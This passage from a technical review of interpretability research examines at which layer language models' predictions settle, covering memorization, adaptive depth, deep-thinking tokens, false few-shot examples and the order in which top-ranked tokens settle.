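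*LogitTrace* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) provides more direct evidence for early commitment. The researchers trained a detector to recognize maths problems that a model had probably seen in training, using the probabilities of the ten digits at each layer. On the suspected training problems, the model showed stronger preferences among the digits in the early and middle layers. Most of the evidence compares old problems with newer ones, which may differ in other ways, so the researchers also fine-tuned a model on a fixed set of problems. The share of these problems that the detector flagged rose from 2.2% before fine-tuning to as much as 45.1% after it.

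The same fine-tuning raised the share of problems the model could complete exactly from 17.8% to 78.5%. The model therefore completed at least a third of the problems exactly without triggering the detector, so verbatim recall doesn't always produce the pattern it detects. The digit probabilities also leave out the rest of the vocabulary, so the most probable digit may not be the most probable token.

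A leaked answer may become a model's top prediction at an early layer but settle there only later. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) reports that an answer's probability peaks, dips and rises again across the layers of Qwen2.5-Math, a model the paper considers to have memorized the answers. In its two comparison models, Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-2-7B, the answer's probability stayed negligible until the final few layers. The dip doesn't prove that the answer lost first place in Qwen2.5-Math, but if it did, the first layer where the answer ranked first would be a poor guide to where the prediction settled.

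Studies of which layers store verbatim text don't answer the question either. In *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) used gradients to trace how training changed Pythia's predictions and found that the lower layers were the most involved. When Dankers and Titov confined memorization to chosen layers, the layer that a different gradient method ranked highest was one of the chosen ones only slightly more than 60% of the time, and the method did particularly badly on Pythia. As further evidence, Eichin and colleagues removed memorization from the final model by changing a small set of parameters, mostly in the lower layers. But *Guess or Recall?* (2025) cites work in which switching off attention in the highest layers also reduced verbatim recall while preserving performance.

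Nobody appears to have directly compared the settling layers of memorized and ordinary training text. Hu measured settling layers in newer models but didn't separate memorized text from the rest. Eichin and colleagues' sequences would suit this comparison because they include passages that appeared more than five times in the training data but that the model can't reproduce. Comparing tokens with the same final probability in these passages and in memorized ones would help separate the effect of memorization from that of confidence. There should be enough tokens to compare, because after 10,000 training steps the 1-billion-parameter Pythia correctly predicted more than 80% of the tokens in memorized sequences and a little over half that share in the sequences it couldn't reproduce.

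## Harder examples and later settling

Image classifiers tend to settle at a later layer on pictures they learn later in training. Belrose and colleagues tested whether the same is true of a language model. They used Pythia 12B, an open model from 2023 with 143 evenly spaced checkpoints (copies saved during training).

### Questions that the model learns late

At each training checkpoint, Belrose and colleagues gave the model multiple-choice questions, with no solved examples in the prompt, and recorded its top answer. From these records they found each question's "iteration learned", the point in training after which the answer no longer changes. They then read the finished model's prediction at each layer to find where its answer settled. On tasks such as PiQA, whose answers are whole sentences, the top prediction is presumably the highest-scoring option rather than a single token.

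The table gives the Spearman rank correlation between the two measures. It is 1 if the measures rank the questions in the same order, −1 if they rank them in opposite orders, and close to 0 if the rankings are unrelated.

| Task | Tuned lens | Logit lens | Final accuracy | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PiQA | 0.660 | 0.620 | 76.1% | 50% |
| QQP | 0.585 | −0.340 | 0.381 (F1 score) | – |
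| ARC-Easy | 0.577 | 0.500 | 69.7% | 25% |
| SST-2 | 0.555 | 0.292 | 64.7% | 50% |
| ARC-Challenge | 0.547 | 0.485 | 32.4% | 25% |
| SciQ | 0.530 | 0.505 | 91.9% | 25% |
| WinoGrande | 0.517 | 0.537 | 63.9% | 50% |
| LogiQA | 0.498 | 0.277 | 21.4% | 25% |
| QNLI | 0.409 | −0.099 | 53.0% | 50% |
| MNLI | 0.395 | 0.435 | 40.4% | 33% |
| RTE | 0.156 | 0.347 | 60.0% | 50% |

The tuned-lens correlations are all positive and average 0.49. The logit-lens correlations average 0.32, are lower than the tuned-lens ones on 8 of the 11 tasks and are negative on two. The square of a correlation is the share of the variation in one ranking that the other accounts for. With the tuned lens, this share is 44% for PiQA and only 2% for RTE.

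On QQP, where the model decides whether two questions mean the same thing, predictions for examples learned later in training tend to settle at later layers under the tuned lens but at earlier layers under the logit lens. The tuned lens's higher correlation doesn't by itself make it the better readout, because that would assume that examples learned later should settle at later layers, which is the claim being tested.

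### Agreement without ability

Iteration learned is calculated without regard to whether the answer is right. On LogiQA, the model did worse than random guessing, yet the tuned-lens correlation was 0.498, close to the 0.530 for SciQ, where it answered 91.9% of questions correctly. The two measures can evidently correlate even on a task the model can't do.

A default answer could produce such agreement. Suppose a model starts training by answering "yes" to all of 100 questions and later switches to "no" for 30 of them, rightly or wrongly. Suppose too that the early layers of the finished model still favor "yes" for those 30, and only the late layers change the answer to "no". The 30 questions then have both a later iteration learned and a later settling layer than the other 70, so the two measures agree perfectly even if the 30 are no harder. Calculating the correlation separately for questions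 with the same final answer would remove this effect.

Settling depth correlates with how the model learned an example. The best evidence that this reflects difficulty comes from PiQA, ARC-Easy and SciQ, where the model clearly has some ability and the tuned-lens correlations are between 0.53 and 0.66. But both measures come from the same model, and Kwok and colleagues found that almost any two difficulty scores correlate in image classifiers. Comparing settling depth with something outside the model, such as how long people take to answer, would be a stronger test.

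### Finding the options before choosing one

Gupta and colleagues studied what happens in a model before its multiple-choice predictions settle. They used four tasks, including MMLU (exam questions with the options A to D) and SST (film reviews to label "positive" or "negative"). Each prompt began with four solved examples. They used the tuned lens to find the average rank of the valid options in the whole vocabulary at each layer.

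The options usually reached the top ranks within the first half of the network, and the choice among them came later. In Pythia-6.9B, the leading MMLU option kept changing, with some preference for A in the middle layers. On the film reviews, "positive" stayed ahead on average until the last layer. This model's prediction will therefore often settle very late if its final label is "negative", but can settle as soon as the options reach the top if it is "positive". Because of this default-answer effect, the prediction for a simple negative review can settle later than the prediction for a puzzling positive one.

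Gupta and colleagues then tested the two stages by activation patching, which copies part of the computation from one run into another. In an MMLU run, they replaced the vector at one layer with the answer-position vector from the same layer of a film-review run. The model still answered with A, B, C or D when they patched an early layer, but it answered the exam question with "positive" or "negative" when they patched a later one.

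The change happened close to the layer where the tuned lens first shows the four MMLU options as the top four tokens. Patching doesn't use a lens, so this agreement is good support for the tuned lens. The patching result also shows that by then the vector already determines which set of options the answer will come from.

The experiment provides less evidence about difficulty. It compares two parts of the same prediction, and the easier part, finding the letters A to D, may only require copying them from the solved examples. Gupta and colleagues describe the later stage as reasoning among the options, but a patch that replaces the whole vector can't distinguish reasoning from a slow change away from a default. The experiment also doesn't show whether predictions settle later for hard exam questions than for easy ones.

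### Longer chains of family relations

Curth, Lawrence and colleagues (2026), in *Do Transformers Use Their Depth Adaptively?*, varied difficulty directly, using short stories about families in which the model must combine a chain of relations. Each relation counts as one hop. In one two-hop story, Michael has a son, John, and John has a sister, Elizabeth, so the model should continue "Elizabeth is Michael's" with "daughter". Each of the 14 possible answers is a single token, so the model has to work out the relation in one pass.

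They generated 100 stories for each length from 2 to 10 hops and tested models from five families with up to 14 billion parameters. At each layer, they used the logit lens to check whether the correct answer ranked first. In most of the smaller models, accuracy began to rise at about the same layer for every story length. In Phi-4-Reasoning, Qwen2-7B, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, it began to rise several layers earlier for the easier stories.

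This is the most direct evidence from pretrained models that harder examples need more layers, but accuracy curves can exaggerate the delay. Suppose that, for stories of every length, 10% of the answers the model eventually gets right rank first by layer 20 and 50% by layer 24. If final accuracy is 90% for short stories and 20% for long ones, accuracy at layer 20 is 9% for short stories and 2% for long ones. Accuracy on long stories doesn't reach 9% until almost layer 24, so their curve seems to rise later even though the timing is identical. Measuring the layer at which accuracy reaches half its final value would remove this effect.

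Fine-tuning provides a cleaner comparison, because all the fine-tuned models learned to solve new stories of the lengths they had trained on. Curth and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 and Pythia models on 1,000 stories. They updated all the weights in some models and used LoRA in others, which trains small additions to existing weights, here only in the attention steps. In the fully fine-tuned models, especially the larger ones, accuracy rose at later layers on longer stories than on shorter ones. The LoRA models solved stories of all lengths at similar depths.

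In specializing this way, the fully fine-tuned models lost their general ability to model language and did worse on stories of 11 to 15 hops. The LoRA models had neither problem. A transformer can therefore learn to settle later on harder problems, but the fully fine-tuned models differ greatly from ordinary language models.

Curth and colleagues also used patching to follow a single relation through the network. They changed one relation in a story, for example from "brother" to "father", to change the model's answer. They then restored one vector at a time from the original run and measured how far the original answer recovered. If restoring the vector at the changed word in some layer brings back the original answer, the answer still depends on information held at that word. If restoring the vector at the last word brings it back, the information has already reached the last word by that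 layer.

In most of the pretrained models, information left the changed word at an earlier layer when the story was longer. In stories that involved only brothers and sisters, it also began to reach the last word earlier, but this didn't hold in stories with more varied relations. A model can therefore use more of its layers on a harder problem by starting sooner, without necessarily finishing later. The fine-tuned models, including those trained with LoRA, started sooner and finished later on longer stories.

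Stories with more hops also have more sentences, so the model must search more text as well as take more reasoning steps. Adding irrelevant sentences to two-hop stories would help show how much of the extra depth comes from length alone.

### The case against adaptive depth

Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They worked mainly with Llama 3.1 70B, skipping one layer at a time while the model processed maths problems. Skipping a layer in the first half changed what many later layers did. Skipping one in the second half had little effect on later layers or on the predictions of future tokens, but it still affected the prediction of the current token. They conclude that the second half mostly adjusts the current prediction instead of producing intermediate results for later use.

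To test whether harder problems shift the work to later layers, they calculated a depth score. For each layer $\ell$, let $e_\ell$ be the effect that skipping it has on computations at future tokens. The score is the average layer number, weighted by this effect:

$$d = \frac{\sum_\ell \ell\, e_\ell}{\sum_\ell e_\ell}.$$

If layer 10 has an effect of 3, layer 30 has an effect of 1 and the others have none, the score is $(10 \times 3 + 30 \times 1)/4 = 15$. More influence from late layers would raise the score. Csordás and colleagues calculated it for maths problems of different difficulty levels from the MATH dataset and for MQuAKE questions with different numbers of hops, using 20 examples for each level. The score didn't rise with difficulty or with the number of hops.

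The depth score can stay flat even if predictions settle later on hard problems. The score measures effects on future tokens, but the settling layer is defined for the current token, which the late layers affect much more.

The score also uses the largest effect across a set of tokens, to catch late layers that the model uses only occasionally. If an easy problem contains even one token that depends on those layers, it can get the same score as a hard problem.

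Using the logit lens, Csordás and colleagues found that each layer's top five tokens began to overlap much more with the model's final top five at about the middle of the network. This doesn't show that the top prediction had settled, because the same five tokens can change order.

The two studies disagree about pretrained models. Csordás and colleagues conclude that processing depth doesn't change with input complexity, while Curth and colleagues found that it sometimes does. Model size is unlikely to explain the disagreement, since Curth and colleagues saw the effect mainly in their larger models, and Llama 3.1 70B, which Csordás and colleagues studied, is larger still. Curth and colleagues point to their closer control of difficulty and their use of single-token answers. A single score for a long answer can hide a delay in the few tokens that require the most work. They make the same argument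 about a 2025 study by Yi Hu, Cai Zhou and Muhan Zhang, which found no systematic link between difficulty and relative depth in language, school maths and competition maths tasks.

The results agree better for models trained on a particular task. When Csordás and colleagues trained small transformers from scratch on maths problems, the models used more of their layers for deeper steps of a calculation. Fine-tuning a Llama model mostly didn't have this effect. Curth and colleagues found a similar contrast between fully fine-tuned and LoRA models, although Csordás and colleagues examined only four examples.

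Csordás and colleagues also asked whether a model with more layers computes anything new. They trained linear maps to predict the vectors at each layer of Qwen 2.5 14B from those at each layer of Qwen 2.5 1.5B. Layers at the same relative depth matched best, which suggests that the larger model spreads similar computations over more layers. If that is right, a prediction that settles two thirds of the way through a small model should settle at a similar relative depth in a larger one, and a later layer number would not by itself mean more complex computation. But even the best match may be poor, and whatever the linear maps fail to predict could include new computation.

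### Deep-thinking tokens

In *Think Deep, Not Just Long*, Chen and colleagues treat late settling as a sign of useful effort. They apply their divergence-based settling depth, $c_t$, to each token of a response and call the token "deep-thinking" if $c_t$ falls in roughly the last 15% of the layers. In a 36-layer model, this means layer 31 or later. The deep-thinking ratio (DTR) of a response with $T$ tokens is the share of such tokens:

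$$\text{DTR} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbf{1}\left[c_t \ge \lceil 0.85\,L\rceil\right].$$

Chen and colleagues tested eight versions of reasoning models, which write out long solutions before answering. The models included gpt-oss-20B and gpt-oss-120B at three reasoning levels. Each model answered every question 25 times on three sets of competition maths problems and on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. The researchers sorted the responses into five equal groups by DTR and measured the correlation between DTR and accuracy across the groups.

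| Measure | Average correlation with accuracy |
|---|---|
| Deep-thinking ratio | 0.687 |
| Self-certainty (how far the output is from a uniform distribution) | 0.605 |
| Negative entropy | 0.571 |
| Log probability | 0.527 |
| Number of tokens | −0.594 |

The correlation was positive in 30 of the 32 combinations of model and benchmark. But each correlation uses only five points, and averaging within the groups hides most of the variation between responses. As a rough guide, a correlation between five independent points must reach 0.878 to be significant at the 5% level, and 12 of the 32 do. The correlation also depends on the choice of distance. For gpt-oss-120B on one set of maths problems, replacing the Jensen–Shannon divergence with KL divergence changed it from 0.869 to −0.698.

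If late settling simply indicated difficulty, these results would be surprising. Models get harder questions wrong more often, so we would expect the wrong answers to have *more* late tokens. Chen and colleagues' explanation is that a model succeeds when it puts more work into each token, but the length of a response also affects the ratio. They print two responses to the same geometry problem:

| Response | Tokens | Deep-thinking ratio | Deep-thinking tokens (calculated) |
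|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 3,725 | 19.0% | About 710 |
| Incorrect | 27,724 | 13.9% | About 3,850 |

The incorrect response contains more than five times as many deep-thinking tokens, but it also has so many more other tokens that its DTR is lower. A higher reasoning level raised gpt-oss-120B's accuracy and lowered its DTR, possibly for the same reason. Chen and colleagues suggest that the model spreads its work over more tokens at the higher level, and they warn that DTR may not be comparable between models or settings.

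Length can't explain everything, because the ratio was also useful when they calculated it from only the first 50 tokens of each response. They generated 48 responses to each problem, kept the half with the highest early ratios and took a majority vote. This matched or beat a vote over all 48 in all eight comparisons and generated about half as many tokens. Differences in difficulty between problems can't explain the result either, because the selection compares responses to the same problem.

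The gains were small. On the 30 problems of AIME 2025, gpt-oss-120B improved from 92.7% to 94.7%, which is less than one problem on average. Another table in the paper gives 90.0% for what appears to be the same vote over all 48 responses. On GPQA, choosing responses by self-certainty scored higher, 76.0% against 74.7%.

No independent group appears to have replicated the link between DTR and accuracy. Hu cites it and measured settling layers in gpt-oss-20B and Qwen3-8B, but did not test whether the answers were correct. In gpt-oss-20B, 85% of tokens settled in the last quarter of the layers, while the two geometry responses from gpt-oss-120B have DTRs of 13.9% and 19.0%. The models, texts and cutoffs differ, but so do the definitions of settling. If one layer gives two tokens probabilities of 60% and 40% and the last layer reverses them, the top prediction changes, but the divergence is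 only about 0.03, well below Chen and colleagues' threshold of 0.5. A token can therefore settle very late by Hu's definition without counting as deep-thinking.

### Late changes after false examples

Late layers can also change an answer for reasons unrelated to the question's difficulty. On ten-hop family stories, Phi-4-Reasoning was up to 50% accurate in the middle of the network but only 10% accurate at the last layer, where the top token was often a run of underscores. Curth and colleagues think this may be partly because later training tuned the model to prompts in a different format. Those predictions settled late even though the middle layers had often produced the correct answer.

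Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023) deliberately produced a similar reversal in *Overthinking the Truth*. They gave language models questions preceded by solved examples, with correct answers in some prompts and false answers in others. After false examples, accuracy peaked in the middle layers and then fell, as the later layers replaced correct answers with ones that fitted the false pattern. Accuracy on the same questions didn't fall this way after correct examples, so the difficulty of the questions can't be the cause.

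A fall in accuracy sets a minimum for how many predictions settle late. If 60% of answers are correct at some layer and 35% at the end, at least 25% of all answers must have changed after that layer. The others may have changed too, for example from one wrong answer to another.

Halawi and colleagues traced the effect to attention in the late layers. In GPT-J, an open model from 2021, switching off only the late attention heads (the separate units of an attention step) improved accuracy almost as much as stopping the computation early. Switching off only the late feed-forward steps had a much smaller effect. Their explanation is that a model doesn't encode whether each solved example is right or wrong until the late layers, so only attention heads there can pass the false pattern on to the new question.

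Belrose and colleagues repeated the experiment with the tuned lens on BLOOM and GPT-Neo models, on which the logit lens works poorly. On a task about how two sentences relate, accuracy after false examples again peaked at an early layer and fell to chance by the last, so the reversal is not limited to the logit lens.

The way a prediction develops across the layers can also reveal a conflict in the prompt, such as a hostile instruction. Belrose and colleagues gave Pythia 12B prompts that included a command to print a particular wrong answer. They trained two outlier detectors on the probabilities of the answer options at each layer in normal runs. On five of nine tasks, the detectors separated normal and altered prompts almost perfectly, and at least one scored 1.00 on a scale where 0.5 is chance. They did much worse on tasks where the command often failed to change the answer. Because the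 detectors used the probabilities from all the layers, the result doesn't show that the altered answers settled later.

After false examples, the language model's prediction settles late, like the image classifier's prediction for the mislabelled ship, because two sources of information disagree. The classifier learned its false label in training, but the language model's false examples are in the prompt, so its prediction on the same question can settle early or late depending on the examples that come before it.

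When a prompt contains harmful context, a prediction from an earlier layer can be better than the final one. *Controlling the Risk of Corrupted Contexts for Language Models via Early-Exiting* (2025) tested models that stop once an intermediate prediction passes a threshold. On most datasets and for a wide range of thresholds, these models were more accurate than the full model when the context was harmful. Some of these thresholds also caused no significant loss of accuracy when the context was helpful.

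## The order in which the top-ranked tokens settle

After the top prediction has settled, the tokens below it can still change places. This matters when a program samples from the model's probabilities, because it will sometimes emit the second or third choice. Lioubashevski and colleagues concluded in their 2024 preprint that the ranks tend to settle in order, first place before second and second before third. They repeated this claim in the version they published in 2025 at ICML, a machine-learning conference, but the numbers in this section come from the preprint.

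### Settling layers in GPT2-XL

Lioubashevski and colleagues ran GPT2-XL, which has 48 layers, on 60,000 tokens from 100 news texts in the CNN/DM dataset. They ranked the vocabulary at each layer with the logit lens and found the layer at which each of the top five places settled. In one of their examples, "toy" settles in first place at layer 44, "ball" in second at layer 45 and "ribbon" in third at layer 46. Fourth place settles at layer 47, and fifth place doesn't settle before the last layer, so it gets no settling layer.

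The analysis covers only the top five ranks because, in at least one of the models studied, the sixth rank settled before the last layer for fewer than 5% of tokens. Findings about the fifth rank may therefore come from a small share of predictions.

For each prediction, the researchers sorted the settling layers from earliest to latest and noted each rank's position. On average, each rank came later than the one above it, and every difference was statistically significant. But with this many tokens, even a slight tendency can be significant. The test also treats the five ranks as independent samples, although they come from the same predictions. How often two ranks settle in the expected order is a better guide to the size of the effect.

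### Counting pairs in order

Lioubashevski and colleagues measured this with a strict version of Kendall's tau, a statistic that compares two orderings pair by pair. A pair of ranks agrees with the expected order only if the higher rank settles at an earlier layer. Most versions of tau ignore ties or treat them as neutral, but this one counts them as disagreements. With $C$ for the number of pairs that agree and $D$ for all the others,

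$$\tau_{\text{strict}} = \frac{C-D}{C+D}.$$

Suppose the top three ranks settle at layers 30, 30 and 35. The first and second ranks tie, which counts as a disagreement, and the third settles after both. Two pairs agree and one disagrees, so tau is $(2-1)/3 = 1/3$.

Every pair counts as either an agreement or a disagreement, so the share of pairs in order is $(1+\tau_{\text{strict}})/2$. GPT2-XL's mean tau was 0.187, so about 59% of pairs were in order, averaged over predictions. The tokens therefore tend to settle in order on average, but many individual predictions depart from this tendency.

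The tendency is probably stronger than 59% suggests, because ties lower the share of pairs we would expect to be in order by chance. Ties should be common, since two neighbouring tokens that trade places both change rank at the same layer. If 20% of pairs tied and the rest were split evenly between in order and reversed, only 40% would be in order and tau would be −0.2. If 59% were in order with the same 20% of ties, 21% would be reversed, a ratio of almost three to one. Without ties, 41% would be reversed, but the mean tau would be the same.

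To compare the result with chance, Lioubashevski and colleagues shuffled the settling layers within each prediction and recalculated the mean tau. They did this 1,000 times, and the real mean was higher than every shuffled one. Shuffling keeps the ties, so this comparison does allow for them.

### Pictures, speech and random weights

They repeated the analysis on a vision model, a speech model and a GPT2-XL with random weights.

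| Model | Data | Mean strict tau | Pairs in order | Predictions with tau above 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL, trained | 60,000 news tokens | 0.187 | 59.4% | 67.4% |
| ViT-L/16, trained | 5,000 pictures | 0.149 | 57.5% | 58.9% |
| Whisper-large, trained | 5,000 audio clips | 0.210 | 60.5% | 63.8% |
| GPT2-XL, random weights | 60,000 news tokens | 0.082 | 54.1% | 49.5% |

ViT-L/16 is a 24-layer vision transformer that classifies images into the 1,000 ImageNet classes. The researchers gave it CIFAR10 images and, at each layer, applied its output matrix to the one vector normally used to predict the class. The same ordering appeared, even though the model ranks far fewer options than a language model does.

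Whisper-large transcribes speech, using an encoder to process the sound and a 32-layer decoder to produce the text. The researchers examined only the decoder, using clips from LibriSpeech, a collection of audiobook recordings. The ordering held only through the third-ranked token. They suspect that it weakens because every decoder layer also receives the encoder's output, which might make the steps less distinct.

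Whisper nevertheless had the highest mean tau. This may be because the calculation for each prediction includes only the ranks down to the lowest one that settled before the last layer. If Whisper's predictions often had only two or three such ranks, its tau would mostly reflect the top of the ranking, where the ordering held.

In the random-weight GPT2-XL, the average position rose through fourth place. Just under half of the predictions had a positive tau, but the mean tau was higher than in all the shuffled versions. Because this model is untrained and its top tokens are arbitrary, Lioubashevski and colleagues conclude that the ordering is inherent to the transformer architecture. They propose that a transformer determines each rank as a separate task. "What the layers after settling still do" covers this explanation and their tests of it.

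The random-weight result is good evidence that the ordering doesn't require training. It doesn't show that the ordering requires a transformer, because many other processes also add a series of updates to a long list of scores.

### Smaller gaps lower in the ranking

The statistics of sorted numbers may be enough to produce the order in which the top-ranked tokens settle. The argument below is an unpublished proposal, and nobody appears to have tested it on settling layers.

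Suppose that the scores of $V$ tokens at some layer are independent draws from a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve) with standard deviation $\sigma$. Most scores lie near the middle, and only a few lie far out at the top, with wider gaps between them. If $z_{(k)}$ is the score in rank $k$, the expected gap to the next rank is approximately

$$\mathbb{E}\left[z_{(k)} - z_{(k+1)}\right] \approx \frac{\sigma}{k\sqrt{2\ln V}}.$$

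For GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, this gives gaps of about 0.21 standard deviations between first and second place, 0.11 between second and third, and 0.07 between third and fourth. The exact values are about 0.01 larger.

Suppose the next layer changes the difference between any two scores by a random amount with a standard deviation of $0.1\sigma$. If each gap has its expected size, the chance that the two tokens swap is about 2% for first and second place, 14% for second and third, and 24% for third and fourth. Changes of equal size therefore keep reordering the lower ranks for longer.

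First place has only one neighbour, while every rank below it can change through a swap with the rank above or the rank below. If tokens only trade places with a neighbour, second place settles at the same layer as first place or at a later one, because the last swap that changes first place also changes second place.

The table shows this for the top three ranks in two cases. In the first, the gaps are equal, so the last swap is equally likely to happen at any of them. In the second, the gaps shrink as $1/k$, and the chance that the last swap happens at a given gap is inversely proportional to the gap's size.

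| Pair of ranks | In order if | Probability with equal gaps | Probability with shrinking gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | Ranks 2 and 3 swap after the last swap of ranks 1 and 2 | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| 1 and 3 | Rank 3 changes after the last swap of ranks 1 and 2 | 2/3 | 5/6 |
| 2 and 3 | Ranks 3 and 4 swap after the last change in rank 2 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| Average share in order | | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| Mean strict tau | | 0 | 0.33 |

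The shrinking gaps raise tau to 0.33, higher than any of the four means that Lioubashevski and colleagues report. Real updates can move a token several places at once, so the exact figure means little, but the effect is clearly large enough to matter.

Even if the gaps were equal, the shuffling test would show an ordering that comes only from how ranks work. About 28% of the pairs would tie, so the shuffled tau would average −0.28, well below the actual value of 0.

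Real language models do have the kind of gaps that the argument needs. Narashiman, Venkatramanan and Seshadri (2026), in *The Geometry of Language Model Logits*, sorted the final logits of ten models from the GPT-2, Pythia, Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5 families as the models processed ten books. With $r$ for a token's rank, the top 2,000 logits closely followed

$$z_{(r)} \approx \mu - \alpha \ln r.$$

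Under this formula, the gap below rank $k$ is $\alpha\ln\frac{k+1}{k}$, which is roughly $\alpha/k$. The slope $\alpha$ was between about 1.4 and 1.7 in the trained models. With $\alpha = 1.5$, the first token is 2.8 times as probable as the second, the second is 1.8 times as probable as the third, and the third is 1.5 times as probable as the fourth.

Narashiman and colleagues found that sorted random numbers from a Gaussian distribution fit the same kind of line almost perfectly, while numbers from a uniform distribution fit it much less well. Gaps that shrink down the ranking are therefore a common result of sorting and don't require a language model. However, a good fit over 2,000 ranks is weak evidence of a good fit over the first five. The study covers only the final logits, so it supports the assumption about gaps but doesn't test the order in which ranks settle.

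The assumption of random disturbances is most plausible for the random-weight GPT2-XL. If its 48 layers added independent updates of equal size, the last one would change the difference between two scores by about 0.20 standard deviations. That is about the same as the expected gap below first place and almost three times the gap below third place. Many predictions would then change at the last layer, and lower ranks would change more often than first place. Real updates aren't fully independent, since each layer works on the output of earlier layers, but the order in which the ranks settle doesn't require a separate task for each rank.

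Researchers could check this directly without a transformer by adding random vectors one at a time, multiplying each running total by a random output matrix, and calculating the settling layers. If the top ranks still settled in order, the random-weight result would not be evidence of anything particular to transformers.

### How the choice of predictions affects the order

Lioubashevski and colleagues kept only predictions whose top-ranked token settled within the first 85% of the layers, which in GPT2-XL means by layer 40. The tokens at other ranks could settle as late as layer 47, so the rule favors predictions in which the top-ranked token settles before the others.

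An invented example shows how large this bias can be. Suppose that each rank is equally likely to settle at any layer from 30 to 47, regardless of when the other ranks settle. There is no ordering in these data, and tau averages −0.06 because of occasional ties. If we then keep only the predictions whose first place settles by layer 40, first place settles before any given lower rank 67% of the time. The lower ranks are still in order with one another only 47% of the time. With three ranks per prediction,

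$$\text{share in order} = \frac{0.67 + 0.67 + 0.47}{3} \approx 0.60, \qquad \tau_{\text{strict}} \approx 0.20.$$

The selection alone produces a tau slightly higher than GPT2-XL's 0.187. With five ranks per prediction, it produces about 0.10, because a smaller share of the pairs involves first place. The bias can therefore be as large as the published effect, but this doesn't show that selection caused that effect, because the real settling layers may have a very different distribution.

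The shuffling test does not correct for this selection, because it shuffles only the predictions that the rule has already kept and so moves their early first-place layers to other ranks. In the invented example, the shuffled tau would average −0.06, and with thousands of predictions the test would show a highly significant ordering where none exists. A fairer test would shuffle the layers before applying the 85% rule. Another option is to calculate tau for ranks 2 to 5 alone, because in this example the rule doesn't affect the order among them.

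The average positions seem to show that the lower ranks settle in order too, but they may have a similar problem. In the "toy" example, the paper ranks only the four settling layers that exist. Suppose it does the same throughout, and that only the top two ranks settle in half the predictions while all five settle in the other half, in no particular order. The average position is then 1.5 when two ranks settle and 3 when five do. The top two ranks settle in both groups, so they average 2.25, while the other three settle only in the second group and average 3. If the number of settled ranks varied more widely, the average would rise at every rank without any real ordering. Using only predictions in which all five ranks settled would avoid this.

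The rule probably also removed far more predictions from the random-weight model. Both models started with the same number of tokens, but the standard error of the mean tau was 0.009 for the random-weight model and 0.004 for the trained model. If tau varied about equally from prediction to prediction in the two models, the random-weight mean comes from only about a fifth as many predictions. The remaining predictions would be unusual ones in which the top-ranked token happened to have a large lead.

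It is also unclear how consistently the researchers applied the rule. The "toy" prediction settles at layer 44 and would fail it, though that example may only be an illustration. In Whisper, the rule requires first place to settle by layer 27, but the paper says all the vectors for one of its tests came from layers 29 to 32, even those taken before first place had settled.

### What the gaps leave unexplained

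Shrinking gaps between logits don't explain why tau is higher in the trained GPT2-XL than in the random-weight one. Narashiman and colleagues found that the slope in Pythia models is about 0.2 before training and rises during it, and a steeper slope means larger gaps. But multiplying all the logits by seven would raise the slope just as much without changing any token's rank. The order in which tokens settle depends on how large the gaps are compared with later updates, so we would need to measure both the gaps and the updates.

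Geva and colleagues found that some updates in a trained model strongly promote the token that takes first place, so the updates are not random disturbances. This promotion could widen the token's lead and help it settle before the others, which may partly explain why tau is higher after training.

The argument fits Whisper only loosely. Sorting any long list of scores tends to produce shrinking gaps, so we might expect the ordering to continue past third place. But successive gaps also become more similar further down the ranking, so the ordering should become harder to detect. The argument also doesn't by itself explain the results of the probe and injection tests that Lioubashevski and colleagues offer as evidence for separate tasks.

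Comparing predictions with different gaps between token scores would help separate the two explanations. After "She put her keys on the", a model might give "table" and "counter" almost the same score, with the third token far behind them and well ahead of the fourth. If gaps control the order, third place should often settle while the first two tokens are still trading places. If the model works through the ranks one at a time, first place should still settle before third.

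No one appears to have independently replicated the ordering result or published a critique of it. The three trained models date from 2019 to 2022. The preprint's abstract says that the ordering occurs "to a lesser extent" in models with both an encoder and a decoder, such as Whisper, but the published abstract omits this qualification. In a plain-language summary for ICML, Lioubashevski and colleagues describe the model as locking in its second-best guess and then its third-best, which sounds much more regular than the finding that 59% of pairs were in order.

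Hu applies their definition of settling to six newer models, but only for the top-ranked token. The method already uses a list of the highest-ranked tokens at each layer, so the same data might show whether the lower ranks also settle in order in those models.

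## What the layers after settling still do

Layers after the settling layer can still change every token's probability, though not which token the model emits under greedy decoding. In Haviv and colleagues' test on facts, the average probability of GPT-2 Medium's final choice fell by about two thirds over the last two layers. A program that stopped two layers early and sampled from the probabilities there would emit that token about three times as often as one that ran every layer. Researchers disagree about what these late layers do and how much of their computation a program can skip.

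### Large updates that keep the order

Geva and colleagues (2022) traced the largest feed-forward sub-updates to a small set of vectors. They grouped each model's vectors into 10,000 clusters by direction, then looked for clusters that were often active when a single sub-update changed the leading token's score by at least 10 in GPT-2 or 5 in WikiLM.

Two groups of vectors stood out, one in the upper layers that promoted unlikely tokens, such as rare words, and one spread throughout the network that promoted common tokens. Together they made up only 1.7% of GPT-2's vectors and 1.1% of WikiLM's. They were active mostly when the input had three tokens or fewer, or when the next token was easy to infer, such as the period at the end of a sentence.

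Geva and colleagues suggest that the vectors promoting unlikely tokens act as "saturation vectors", which pass the distribution on without changing its top tokens. They infer this from the vectors' position in the last layers, where the model has often already reached its final prediction. Switching the vectors off would test this more directly.

An update can also keep the top tokens in order while changing their probabilities. Suppose the top two tokens have logits of 20 and 18, and 50,000 others have logits of 0. The top token's probability is 88%. If an update lowers only the top two logits, each by 10, their order stays the same, but the top token's probability drops to 29% and the 50,000 unlikely tokens together have 67%. A saturation vector could therefore greatly reduce the probability of a settled prediction.

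### A final stage of inference

*The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (Lad, Lee and colleagues, 2024) also proposes that the last layers adjust confidence. It divides a model's computation into four stages. The early layers combine neighbouring tokens into words and names, the next build features of the text, and later layers turn these features into candidate predictions. In the fourth stage, "residual sharpening", the last layers remove features that are no longer useful.

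Their evidence for the fourth stage comes largely from two types of feed-forward neuron. Prediction neurons strongly raise the logits of a few tokens, and suppression neurons strongly lower them. Prediction neurons become common around the middle of the network and peak at about 85% of its depth. After that, suppression neurons outnumber them and are most common in the final layers.

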